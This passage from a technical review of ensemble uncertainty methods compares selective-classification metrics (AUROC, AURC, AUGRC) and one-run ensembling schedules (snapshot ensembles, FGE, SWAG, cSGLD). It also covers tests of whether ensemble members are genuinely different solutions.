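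Calibration error is useful for checking one model before deployment, preferably with both binned and bin-free estimates. It cannot show which ensemble is best, because even a perfect estimate would not measure how well each model separates the classes.

### Detecting a model's own errors

A clinic that sends doubtful cases to a doctor wants the model's confidence to be low when it is wrong. To measure this, researchers treat the model's errors as the positives in a detection task and compute the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Here, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen error has lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct prediction. A value of 1 means that confidence separates errors from correct predictions perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

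Here are two invented models that give the same confidences on the same ten inputs:

| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Model Q | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | right |

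P's four errors all have lower confidence than its six correct answers, so its AUROC is 1. Q corrects three of those errors and changes nothing else. Its remaining error has lower confidence than seven of its nine correct answers, so its AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. P has the higher AUROC, but wherever the clinic sets its threshold, it accepts at least as many wrong answers from P as from Q.

Each model's own errors serve as the positives. P is scored on detecting four errors among ten predictions and Q on detecting one, so the two scores come from different tasks. Ashukha and colleagues therefore reject the comparison between models. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, liken it to comparing two systems on two different datasets, one of which may be easier. Their own CIFAR-10 results include a mild case of the problem. After calibration, a RepVGG network had a lower normalised error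 rate than VGG19 (0.053 against 0.068, where 1 is the error of a constant prediction), but its AUROC was also slightly lower (0.915 against 0.918).

Out-of-domain detection does not have this problem. For every model, the positives are the images from another distribution and the negatives are the ordinary test images, so AUROCs are comparable across models. Adversarial images can be an exception, because an attack usually tailors the alterations to each model. Error AUROC is also valid for comparing two confidence scores computed from the same predictions, such as the top probability and the entropy of all the probabilities.

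### From confidence thresholds to rejection rates

Accuracy-confidence curves, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used for deep ensembles, plot a model's accuracy on the images where its confidence exceeds a threshold, for every threshold from 0 to 1. They depend strongly on temperature. If a two-class network's confidence on an image is 0.90 at a temperature of 1, it is 0.75 at a temperature of 2. At the higher temperature, only images whose confidence was above 0.988 at a temperature of 1 pass a threshold of 0.90. The network's accuracy above 0.90 may rise because fewer images pass, even though its predictions and its ranking of the images are the same.

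Ashukha and colleagues recommend fixing the share of rejected images instead. An accuracy-rejection curve shows each model's accuracy on the images that remain after its least confident 10%, 20% and so on are rejected. Temperature has no effect on this curve with two classes and a small effect with more, because rescaling then affects an image with one strong rival class differently from an image with many weak ones. The curve ranks P and Q correctly. Q is more accurate with no rejections (90% against 60%) and when each rejects two inputs (88% against 75%), and they tie at 100% once each rejects four.

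The area under this curve gives one number per model. Most papers report its mirror image, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where coverage is the share of inputs the model accepts and risk is the error rate among them. With $R_k$ as the error rate among the $k$ most confident predictions,

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k$$

A lower AURC is better. For P it is 0.113 and for Q 0.034.

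### A dispute over confident mistakes

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert et al., 2024) criticizes this replacement too. It argues that AURC, and with it the accuracy-rejection curve, puts far too much weight on a few very confident errors. An error on the most confident input counts in every $R_k$, adding 1 to $R_1$ and 1/2 to $R_2$, while an error on the least confident input counts only in $R_n$. With ten inputs, the most confident error adds 0.293 to AURC and the least confident one adds 0.010.

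This can reverse a ranking. Suppose two more models each make ten predictions, sorted from most to least confident. Model R is wrong on its 1st, 9th and 10th, and model S is wrong on its 4th, 5th, 7th and 8th.

| | Accuracy | Error AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model R | 70% | 0.67 | 0.324 | 0.115 |
| Model S | 60% | 0.58 | 0.276 | 0.180 |

R makes fewer mistakes and ranks them better, but its AURC is worse. The last column holds the metric that Traub and colleagues propose instead, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. It replaces the error rate among accepted inputs with the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong. Accepting one input and getting it wrong then counts as one error in ten instead of a 100% error rate. For ordinary right-or-wrong errors, the metric depends only on accuracy and error AUROC:

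$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC})\cdot \mathrm{acc}\cdot(1-\mathrm{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\mathrm{acc})^2$$

This metric is half the probability that, for two randomly drawn inputs, the model either gets both wrong or gets one wrong with higher confidence than the one it gets right. It falls whenever accuracy or AUROC rises while the other stays fixed. Unlike AUROC alone, it ranks Q (0.025) ahead of P (0.080).

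Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and on five of them the three best confidence scores changed when AUGRC replaced AURC. On CIFAR-10, the entropy of a dropout network did better on AURC than a second method that was more accurate and ranked errors better. A handful of the second method's 446 errors caused this. The images behind those errors were ambiguous or had wrong labels, so the method's worse AURC mostly reflected problems in the dataset.

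*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) cites the critique but still uses AURC. It shows that AURC is a weighted average error in which each input has a weight of $-\ln(1-G)$, where $G$ is the share of inputs with lower or equal confidence. The weights average 1. An error at the median confidence has a weight of 0.69, and one at the 99th percentile has a weight of 4.6. The paper also proves that estimates from a finite test set are biased but approach the true value as the set grows. These results don't refute the critique, because the formula only makes the heavy weighting of confident errors explicit.

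The malware study kept AURC because its detectors should be most reliable on the few files they are surest about, and AUGRC gives that region less weight. The choice made little difference, since AUGRC and a normalised form of AURC ranked the methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. For a user who accepts only the surest predictions, a confident error is worse than a doubtful one, so AURC may be the better summary. For a general comparison of ensembles on data with some wrong labels, AUGRC is safer. However, *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) notes that when two confidence scores share the same predictions, accuracy is equal and AUGRC orders the scores exactly as AUROC does, so AUGRC adds no independent evidence in that case.

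Both areas depend only on the order of the confidences, which Estienne and colleagues consider a major flaw. When they calibrated a VGG19 network on CIFAR-100, its ECE fell from 0.197 to 0.044, but its AURC worsened slightly, from 0.082 to 0.092. They propose a family of scores based on the cost of rejecting a prediction. For a given cost, the user accepts a prediction if its predicted chance of being wrong is below that cost, and the score penalises each rejection and each accepted error. Averaging over all possible costs gives a proper scoring rule. With very many classes, one member of the family equals the error rate plus the Brier score of the confidence. Another penalises confident errors more heavily, and calibration improved the VGG19 network's score on it from 0.97 to 0.50.

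Traub and colleagues, by contrast, count sensitivity to calibration as a defect in this setting. The two views suit different uses of the confidences. People who read them as probabilities need a score that reacts to miscalibration, but those who find the rejection threshold by trial on labelled data need only the order. Estienne and colleagues concede that their scores may not suit this second case. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, neither AURC nor AUGRC distinguishes minor errors from serious ones. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems with errors at the same places in the confidence ranking have the same AURC, even if one system's errors are far more serious.

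### Rankings that change with the data

Even a sound metric's score depends on chance, because it varies with the training set, random seed and test set. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of small training sets. They compared six methods, including deep ensembles, dropout and variational inference, on one synthetic and four real regression tasks, where the network predicts a number instead of a class. All the networks were small, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. For each training size from 30 to 500 examples, they drew 50 random training sets, trained every method on each, and scored it on one fixed test set. Their main score was the continuous ranked probability score, a proper score for predicted distributions over numbers.

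From the 50 results they estimated the probability that dropout has a better average score than a deep ensemble:

| Training examples | 30 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy use of buildings | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – |
| Strength of concrete | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Robot arm | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
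| Yacht resistance | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |

On the synthetic data, the ensemble is almost certainly better with 30 examples, and dropout is almost certainly better with 50. On the energy data, the ranking reverses between 100 and 200 examples, and on the concrete data it is unclear which method is better with 200. Even when one method is almost certainly better on average, a single new experiment may not show it. On the synthetic data with 50 examples, dropout led by 0.015, but it would come out ahead in only 72% of repeats with a new training set.

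A companion paper by the same group, *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026), splits the variance of a score into evaluation noise, which remains when the trained network is fixed, and variation between training runs. Variation between runs caused most of the differences in stability between methods. In the worst case, on data about bicycle rentals in Seoul, a single run of a single network had only a 5.9% chance of landing within 10% of the average over repeated runs. Deep ensembles also had unstable regions on some datasets. The paper attributes part of the instability to networks that learn to predict their own noise level, which ordinary classifiers don't do. These figures are therefore a reason for caution with small datasets, but weak evidence of how much a ranking on CIFAR or ImageNet would move.

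Neither study varied the test set, and the choice of test images adds uncertainty. Suppose two ensembles have error rates of 5.0% and 5.3% on 10,000 images. If exactly one ensemble is right on 400 of those images, the 95% interval for the difference is 0.3 ± 0.4 percentage points, so their order is uncertain. If they make nearly the same mistakes, and exactly one is right on only 60 images, the interval is 0.3 ± 0.15 points and the order is fairly safe. A reader cannot tell these cases apart from the two error rates alone.

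A paired bootstrap estimates how much the difference between two methods' scores would vary across test sets, for any metric that can be recomputed on a subset. It repeatedly resamples the test set with replacement, keeping the size the same, then scores both methods on each sample and records the difference. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) used it to compare language models trained with different scoring rules. One model's Brier score was 0.013 better than the base model's, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.026 but a 99% interval that included zero.

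Finite test data makes some rankings much less certain than others. Traub and colleagues resampled each test set 500 times and found that the ranking of their confidence scores was largely stable, so most of the changes they report come from the switch from AURC to AUGRC rather than from chance. By contrast, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) examined a benchmark that ranks networks by how closely their mistakes match those of humans, and found that any of the top ten could have been second. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) proposes reporting a set of plausible ranks for each competitor instead of a single rank.

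Resampling the test images doesn't change the trained networks, so it misses the variation between training runs. Accounting for variation from both the test images and training requires training each method several times. For deep ensembles, an approximation that takes less compute is to train one larger pool of networks and score many different subsets of it, although subsets that share members vary less than fully separate ensembles would. This doesn't work for snapshot ensembles, because each repeat takes another full training run.

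## Building an ensemble from one training run

Training a network repeatedly takes a lot of computing, whether to measure how stable a ranking is or to build an ensemble. When Huang and colleagues introduced snapshot ensembles in 2017, training one large network could take weeks even on fast hardware, and a deep ensemble of five took five times as much computing. They aimed to get several ensemble members in the time needed to train one network.

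Their method depends on the learning rate, the number that sets how far the weights move at each training step. An ordinary run starts with a high rate, so the network moves quickly across the loss landscape but can't settle at a low point. Developers then lower the rate once or twice late in the run, and the error drops sharply each time. Earlier work on cyclic learning rates had found that lowering the rate much sooner reduces accuracy only slightly. A run of normal length can therefore descend to a low point several times.

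### The snapshot schedule

A snapshot ensemble takes five steps:

1. Divide the run's $T$ training steps into $M$ cycles of equal length.
2. Start each cycle at a high learning rate $\alpha_0$ and lower it almost to zero along a cosine curve.
3. Save a copy of the weights at the end of the cycle, when the loss is low.
4. Raise the rate back to $\alpha_0$ at once and continue from the same weights. The large steps push the network away from the solution it has just reached.
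5. After the last cycle, average the predicted probabilities of the last $m$ snapshots, where $m$ can be anything up to $M$.

The learning rate at step $t$ is

$$\alpha(t) = \frac{\alpha_0}{2}\left(\cos\left(\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{mod}(t-1,\lceil T/M\rceil)}{\lceil T/M\rceil}\right)+1\right)$$

The mod term counts the steps since the last restart. For example, take 200 epochs (passes through the training set) on CIFAR with five cycles and a restart rate of 0.2. With 64 images per step, an epoch has 782 steps, so the run has 156,400 steps and each cycle has 31,280, or 40 epochs. Every cycle follows the same curve:

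| Epochs since restart | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 39 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.200 | 0.171 | 0.100 | 0.029 | 0.0003 | almost 0 |

The developer saves snapshots after epochs 40, 80, 120, 160 and 200. A developer who doesn't use all five drops the earliest first, because they have had the least training.

### The original results and two controls

Huang and colleagues gave every method the same training budget: 300 epochs for DenseNets, in six cycles, and 200 for ResNets, in five. These are their error rates on CIFAR-100, with a restart rate of 0.2 for the snapshot ensembles:

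| | ResNet-110 | Wide ResNet-32 | DenseNet-40 | DenseNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 28.02% | 23.55% | 24.42% | 19.25% |
| Checkpoints without cycles | 26.97% | 22.81% | 24.63% | 19.30% |
| New random weights each cycle | 24.54% | 21.38% | 22.51% | 18.38% |
| Snapshot ensemble | 24.19% | 21.56% | 21.93% | 17.41% |

The snapshot ensemble had a lower error rate than the single network every time. DenseNet-100 improved by 1.8 points in one comparison but by only 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, from 3.74% to 3.44%. The single-network figures for the DenseNets come from an earlier paper, so small differences in training setup may account for part of those gains. The experiments measured only error rates, not the quality of the predicted probabilities.

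The two middle rows are controls. In the first, the researchers kept the ordinary learning-rate schedule and saved the same number of checkpoints at equal intervals. This made little difference for the DenseNets and improved the other two by about a point or less. Checkpoints saved before the drops in learning rate are inaccurate, and those saved afterwards are too similar to add much. Most of the benefit therefore depends on the restarts.

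For the second control, they kept the cosine cycles but gave the network new random weights at the start of each cycle. The result is a deep ensemble whose members each get only a fifth or a sixth of the usual training. It did well on CIFAR-100, and for the Wide ResNet it was slightly better than the snapshots in the table. But on CIFAR-10 it was worse than a single network for all four architectures. Fifty epochs are too few to train a large network from scratch, whereas the sixth snapshot has had 300 epochs of training.

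This advantage shrinks as the budget grows. When the researchers varied the budget for DenseNet-40 from 60 to 300 epochs, the re-initialised networks did badly with short runs but improved quickly with longer ones. With enough epochs, they would become a full deep ensemble and overtake the snapshots.

On CIFAR-100, a DenseNet-40 snapshot ensemble was about as accurate as two independent networks trained for 300 epochs each. It took half as much training, but it needs six predictions per image, one from each snapshot, instead of two. The paper's plots of weights and predictions suggest that the snapshots differ from one another, but not that they differ as much as independent networks do.

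On ImageNet, the gain from snapshot ensembling depended on the number of cycles. With a budget of 90 epochs, a single ResNet-50 had an error of 24.01%, while a snapshot ensemble had an error of 23.33% with two cycles of 45 epochs and 23.96% with three cycles of 30. Huang and colleagues suspect that 30 epochs are too few for the network to converge on such a large dataset.

### Fast geometric ensembling

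*Fast geometric ensembling* (FGE) came out of the work on curved low-loss paths between independently trained networks. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* tested how far apart two networks on such a path must be for ensembling them to help. For a ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, the researchers ensembled the network at one end of the path with networks further along it. The ensemble's error began to fall when the second network was about a tenth of the way along, and from about 40% of the way it was as low as when the two end networks were ensembled.

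If short moves are enough, long cycles are unnecessary. FGE first trains a network normally for about 80% of the budget, then switches to cycles of only two to four epochs. The learning rate falls in a straight line from $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_2$ and rises back again. With $t$ as the fraction of the cycle completed,

$$\alpha = \begin{cases}(1-2t)\,\alpha_1 + 2t\,\alpha_2 & 0 < t \le \tfrac12\\ (2-2t)\,\alpha_2 + (2t-1)\,\alpha_1 & \tfrac12 < t \le 1\end{cases}$$

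FGE saves the weights in the middle of each cycle, where the learning rate is lowest. For ResNet-164, the budget was 150 epochs, and the learning rate cycled between $\alpha_1 = 0.05$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.0005$. After 125 epochs of ordinary training, four-epoch cycles produced members at epochs 127, 131, 135, 139, 143 and 147. Successive members were about 7 units apart in weight space, compared with about 40 for snapshots of the same network.

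The researchers compared FGE, snapshots and independent networks at equal training cost. With a budget of three runs, they ran each method three times and pooled all the members. For ResNet-164, the error rates were:

| | Independent networks | Snapshot ensembles | FGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, one run | 21.5% | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| CIFAR-100, three runs | 18.59% | 18.91% | 18.21% |
| CIFAR-10, one run | 4.72% | 4.66% | 4.54% |
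| CIFAR-10, three runs | 3.77% | 4.30% | 3.98% |
| Members after three runs | 3 | 12 | 18 |

FGE beat the snapshot ensembles on both datasets. But the methods used equal compute only for training, not for prediction. After three runs, the snapshot ensembles had four times as many members as the deep ensemble but were still less accurate on both datasets. FGE needed 18 predictions per image to beat three independent networks on CIFAR-100, and it lost to them on CIFAR-10.

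FGE is most attractive when a trained network already exists. Training a pretrained ResNet-50 for five more epochs produced three new networks. The pretrained network had an ImageNet error of 23.87%, and the ensemble of all four had an error of 23.31%. This is about the same as the best ImageNet result for snapshot ensembles, which took a full 90-epoch run.

### SWAG

FGE keeps the networks it visits. SWAG, short for SWA-Gaussian, uses them to fit a bell curve over the weights and then draws new networks from it. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, built it on stochastic weight averaging (SWA). SWA continues training a good network at a fairly high constant learning rate, so that the weights keep moving around a low-loss region, and averages the weights it passes through:

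$$\theta_{\mathrm{SWA}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\theta_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the $i$-th saved set of weights and $T$ is the number of saves. The average is a single network. SWAG also measures how much the saved weights vary. Suppose a network has only two weights, and three saves give (1.2, 1.8), (1.0, 2.0) and (0.8, 2.2). The averages are 1 and 2. Each weight's variance is the average of its squares minus the square of its average. For the first weight, this is 1.027 − 1, or 0.027.

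These variances, $\Sigma_{\mathrm{diag}}$, treat the weights as unrelated. In the example, though, one weight rose whenever the other fell. If SWAG drew the two separately, it would often raise both, a change that training never made. It therefore adds a second term, $\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}$, from the last $K$ saves. For each one it stores the difference between the weights and their running average. New networks come from

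$$\mathcal{N}\left(\theta_{\mathrm{SWA}},\ \tfrac12\left(\Sigma_{\mathrm{diag}} + \Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}\right)\right)$$

The factor of one half is there because both terms include the variance of each weight, so their plain sum would count it twice.

On CIFAR, Maddox and colleagues trained for 300 epochs, collected weights once per epoch after epoch 160, and drew 30 networks to make predictions. SWAG stores $K+2$ vectors the size of the network, however many members it draws. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a layer using averages taken from the training data. In networks that use it, these averages must be recomputed for each draw by passing all or some of the training images through the sampled network before it can predict.

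For a PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, one SWAG run had a negative log-likelihood of 0.660. A deep ensemble had 0.692 with three networks and 0.648 with five. SWAG therefore seems to perform about as well as four or five independent networks, but these scores were measured before temperature scaling. Maddox and colleagues attribute SWAG's lead over the three-network ensemble to better calibration, which a fitted temperature could also have improved. SWAG also used 30 predictions per image.

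A more basic limit is that the fitted curve's low-rank term covers only $K$ directions in weight space, for example 20, while a network has millions of weights. Maddox and colleagues expect SWAG to underestimate the variance in random directions, because training hardly moves the weights along them. The curve also has a single peak at the average, so SWAG describes one region in more detail but doesn't find others.

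### Cyclical SGLD

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds random noise to each training step:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha g + \epsilon\sqrt{2\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $g$ is the gradient (slope) of the negative log-posterior, estimated from a small batch of data, and $\epsilon$ is standard bell-curve noise. The middle term moves the weights towards higher posterior probability, and the noise keeps them from stopping there. With suitably shrinking steps and unlimited time, the weights would visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. In a run of realistic length, SGLD's small steps keep the weights near one solution.

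Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning*, combined SGLD with the cosine schedule of snapshot ensembles. Their method, cSGLD, trains without noise for most of each cycle, then adds noise near the end, when the steps are small, and saves several sets of weights. On CIFAR, they used four 50-epoch cycles with a restart rate of 0.5 and saved three ensemble members per cycle. The noise was on for the last 10 epochs of each cycle on CIFAR-10 and the last three on CIFAR-100.

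In a toy test with 25 separate peaks in two dimensions, four runs of ordinary SGLD found four peaks, while four runs of cSGLD found them all. A network's weight space is vastly larger, so the results for a ResNet-18 are more informative:

| | Members | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 5.29% | 23.61% |
| SGLD | 20 | 5.20% | 23.23% |
| Snapshot ensemble | 4 | 4.46% | 20.83% |
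| cSGLD | 12 | 4.29% | 20.55% |

Four snapshots clearly improved on a single network, while twenty members from one SGLD run barely did. Noise and extra samples helped much less than the restarts. Zhang and colleagues attribute cSGLD's lead over snapshots to better coverage of the region around each solution, but cSGLD also averaged three times as many predictions.

Running cSGLD four times from separate starting points reduced the CIFAR-100 error further, from 20.55% to 19.37%, but used four times the training compute. One run with four cycles evidently did not provide all the benefit of separate runs.

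### Choosing a schedule

The four methods differ mainly in how far the weights travel between members:

| | Before collecting members | Learning rate while collecting | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot ensemble | No separate training | Cosine cycles, often 40–50 epochs | One per cycle |
| FGE | Ordinary training, about 80% of the budget | Straight-line cycles, 2–4 epochs | One per cycle |
| SWAG | Ordinary training | Constant and fairly high | Any number of draws |
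| cSGLD | No separate training | Cosine cycles of about 50 epochs, with late noise | Several per cycle |

Someone with a trained network can train it for a few more epochs with FGE or SWAG, while snapshot ensembles and cSGLD suit a run that starts from scratch. Snapshot ensembles also require setting the learning-rate cycles.

With a fixed budget, more cycles mean more members but less time for each to settle. Huang and colleagues varied the number of cycles for a DenseNet-40 on CIFAR-100 with 300 epochs in total:

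| Cycles | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs per cycle | 150 | 75 | 50 | 37.5 | 30 |
| Error | 22.92% | 22.07% | 21.93% | 21.89% | 22.16% |

Two cycles were too few, but the differences between four and ten are small enough to be due to chance. Huang and colleagues recommend four to eight cycles, but that range doesn't suit every dataset, since three were too many for their ImageNet training budget.

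The alternative is to fix the cycle length and extend the run. Twenty snapshots with 40-epoch cycles take 800 epochs, so the ensemble now requires extra training. For the same number of members, cSGLD with three saves per cycle needs a third as many cycles, but Ashukha and colleagues note that its members are therefore more alike than snapshots from separate cycles.

A higher learning rate at each restart pushes the network further from its last solution, which should make the members differ more, but the network then has to recover more lost accuracy. In the original CIFAR experiments, a restart rate of 0.2 beat 0.1 in six of eight comparisons. Both exceptions used the Wide ResNet, so the rate is worth tuning for each architecture.

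Later snapshots are usually more accurate, and adding the second and third members brings the largest gains, so someone with little computing power at prediction time can keep only the last two or three snapshots. Keeping just the final one is risky because, in about half of the original experiments, it was no better on its own than a network trained on an ordinary schedule.

The extra computing needed for predictions can outweigh the reduction in training. On CIFAR, Ashukha and colleagues found that snapshots, cSGLD and FGE on average matched deep ensembles with two to five times fewer training epochs, but needed up to 25 times as much computing for predictions. They also found that a poor choice of cycle length, maximum rate or saving schedule could remove the training advantage. Snapshots may still take less computing overall for a model that makes a few thousand predictions, but probably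 not for one that serves millions of users.

### Recent uses in chemistry and route planning

Recent papers often use "snapshot ensemble" for checkpoints saved without any restarts, which is closer to the first control than to the original method. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested such an ensemble in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*. Their networks predict the energy of a group of carbon atoms and the forces on them, replacing much slower quantum-mechanical calculations. After the training loss had levelled off, they saved a checkpoint every 100 epochs. They compared 100 of these checkpoints with 100 networks trained from different random weights.

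On test data similar to the training data, the two ensembles had similar average errors and uncertainty levels, although the checkpoints took one training run instead of 100. The checkpoints' root-mean-square error was somewhat higher, at 7.2 against 6.2 meV per atom for energies and 5.5 against 4.9 meV/Å for forces. In both ensembles, uncertainty correlated only weakly with the size of the error, so the ensembles' similarity is weak evidence that the checkpoints were 100 different solutions.

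Neither ensemble was reliable far from the training data. When Kurniawan and colleagues stretched or compressed the crystals, the predictions became overconfident, and under extreme changes the uncertainty levelled off or fell as the errors grew. Ensembles made with dropout or resampled training data had the same problem. SWAG is also used in this field. *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing* (2025) describes it as a way to estimate uncertainty from the weights.

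In *Graph Neural Networks are Heuristics*, Min and Gomes (2026) combined five checkpoints from one training run without restarts to solve the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Each checkpoint proposed a complete tour in one pass, and they kept the shortest of the five. This reduced the average excess over the optimal length from 5.55% to 4.77% with 100 cities, and from 13.30% to 12.39% with 500.

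Picking the shortest tour is safer than averaging probabilities because an extra checkpoint can never make the chosen tour longer. Even small differences between checkpoints therefore help. Averaging in a poor checkpoint can make the result worse than using the best checkpoint alone.

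## Testing whether the members are different solutions

A snapshot ensemble takes less compute to train than independent networks, but it has little benefit if its members all make the same mistakes. To check this, a developer needs each member's predicted probabilities on a few thousand held-out images. The developer also needs predictions from two or three independently trained networks for comparison, because even independent networks agree on most images. The quickest test compares the predicted classes. Comparing the probabilities is more sensitive, and evaluating networks whose weights lie on the straight line between those of two members takes the most work.

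### Disagreement

Disagreement is the share of test images on which two members predict different classes. It needs no labels and reveals members that are nearly identical. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) measured it for BatchEnsemble, which makes all its members from one shared set of weights by rescaling the inputs and outputs of each layer. With four members trained on handwritten digits, disagreement was close to zero, whereas the members of a deep ensemble of the same small networks clearly differed.

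Raw disagreement depends heavily on accuracy. Two networks that are right on 99% of images can disagree on at most 2% of them, while two that are right on 70% can disagree on up to 60%. A bad member can therefore look diverse just because it makes more errors. Fort and colleagues correct for this by dividing a network's disagreement with a reference network by the first network's error rate. If both networks have an error rate of 10% and disagree on 12% of the images, the normalised disagreement is 1.2.

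They also worked out what to expect in two idealised cases. Let $r_0$ be the error rate of the reference network, $r$ that of the other network and $C$ the number of classes. If the two networks make their mistakes independently, their disagreement before normalising is

$$d_{\text{upper}} = r_0 + r - \frac{C}{C-1}\,r_0\,r$$

Adding the two error rates counts twice the images that both networks get wrong. The last term removes this double count, along with the images on which both predict the same wrong class. In the opposite case, the other network is just a damaged copy of the reference, with a random share of its predictions changed to other classes. Then

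$$d_{\text{lower}} = \frac{r-r_0}{1-\frac{C}{C-1}\,r_0}$$

With ten classes and a reference accuracy of 90%, the normalised values are:

| Accuracy of the other network | 90% | 85% | 80% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 1.89 | 1.56 | 1.39 | 1.22 |
| Damaged copy | 0 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

A normalised disagreement of 0.75 is good evidence of a different solution if the other network is 90% accurate, but a damaged copy with 70% accuracy also reaches that value, so the measure has to be read together with accuracy. The two cases are reference points rather than strict bounds, because two networks with 10% error could reach 2.0 if they never erred on the same image.

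Disagreement ignores confidence. If one member gives cat a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.55, they count as agreeing, although averaging them gives the ensemble a confidence of 0.75, which is far from both.

### Differences in the probabilities

The Jensen–Shannon divergence catches such differences. For each image it measures how far each member's probabilities $p_m$ are from the ensemble average $\bar p$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and averages over the $M$ members:

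$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{c} p_m(c)\,\log\frac{p_m(c)}{\bar p(c)}$$

It is zero if all members give the same probabilities. It is 0.10 for the photograph in the first section, where members A and C favoured cat and B favoured dog, but only 0.003 if B is left out.

A difference in temperature can also produce divergence. Suppose a developer copies member A and divides the copy's logits by 0.5, which raises its probability for cat from 0.67 to 0.87. The copy has learned nothing new, but the divergence between the two is 0.03, more than ten times the divergence between A and C. So it makes sense to give each member its best temperature before comparing probabilities, even though the ensemble itself should be scaled only after averaging.

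Huang and colleagues used a simpler measure, the correlation between two snapshots' softmax outputs. For a DenseNet-100 trained without restarts, the last three checkpoints were highly correlated. Snapshots from a cyclic run were less correlated with one another, and all of them were accurate, unlike the early checkpoints of the ordinary run. This is evidence that restarts help. But any two accurate networks have correlated outputs, because both give most of the probability to the right class. Without independent networks for comparison, these correlations can't show how close the snapshots came to a deep ensemble.

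### The straight line between two members

A developer can test whether two members share a basin by blending their weights. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the weights of two networks. The barrier is the highest error on the line minus the average error of the two ends, and they treated anything below 2 percentage points as no barrier.

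Lion and colleagues extended the test to whole ensembles. They blended all the members in random proportions and compared the blended network's accuracy with the average of the members' accuracies, weighted by the same proportions. Their networks used layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation, so there were no stored averages to recompute after blending.

A high barrier means that the members are in different basins and that averaging their weights would produce a bad network, but it is a poor guide to how much their predictions differ. Frankle and colleagues counted the images that two networks classified differently and found no relationship between this count and the barrier for ordinary networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Pairs with no barrier disagreed about as often as pairs with a high one.

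For pruned networks, which had most of their weights removed, the two measures did move together. Two pruned ResNet-20 networks in separate basins disagreed on about 1,100 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, while two in the same basin disagreed on about 350. Part of that drop came from better accuracy, since the error rate also fell from 11% to 8.5%. But disagreement also fell as a share of the maximum possible at those error rates, from 50% to 21%.

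The distance between two sets of weights is an even poorer guide. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) trained adapters, small trainable additions to a frozen network, from 15 random seeds. The weight changes from two seeds were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.026, because one of the two matrices in each adapter starts with random values and hardly changes in training. But the adapters computed nearly the same function, and averaging them brought almost no gain.

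Forcing members apart in weight space doesn't reliably make them different solutions either. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) tested a training method that enforces orthogonality, but the members' internal representations were about as similar as those of an ordinary random ensemble.

When the tests conflict, the comparison of predictions should decide. The line test is more useful for understanding why members are similar.

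### One run compared with several

Fort and colleagues carried out the best-known comparison in 2019. They trained two small convolutional networks and a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90% respectively. Checkpoints from the same training run made largely similar predictions. Networks from different random initialisations had almost orthogonal weights and their predictions differed much more, with all pairs of runs about equally dissimilar.

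They also sampled new networks around each finished solution by stepping in random directions, using dropout, and drawing from two Gaussian distributions fitted to weights from the last part of the training run, one of which resembles SWAG. Some samples lay far from the original solution in weight space, but their predictions stayed close to those of the original.

Fort and colleagues plotted each network's normalised disagreement with a reference solution against its accuracy, and added the curves for independent mistakes and damaged copies. Samples around one solution became more diverse mainly by becoming less accurate, much as a damaged copy would. Independent networks had both high accuracy and high disagreement, but they did not reach the curve for independent mistakes, presumably because some images are hard for any network of the same design.

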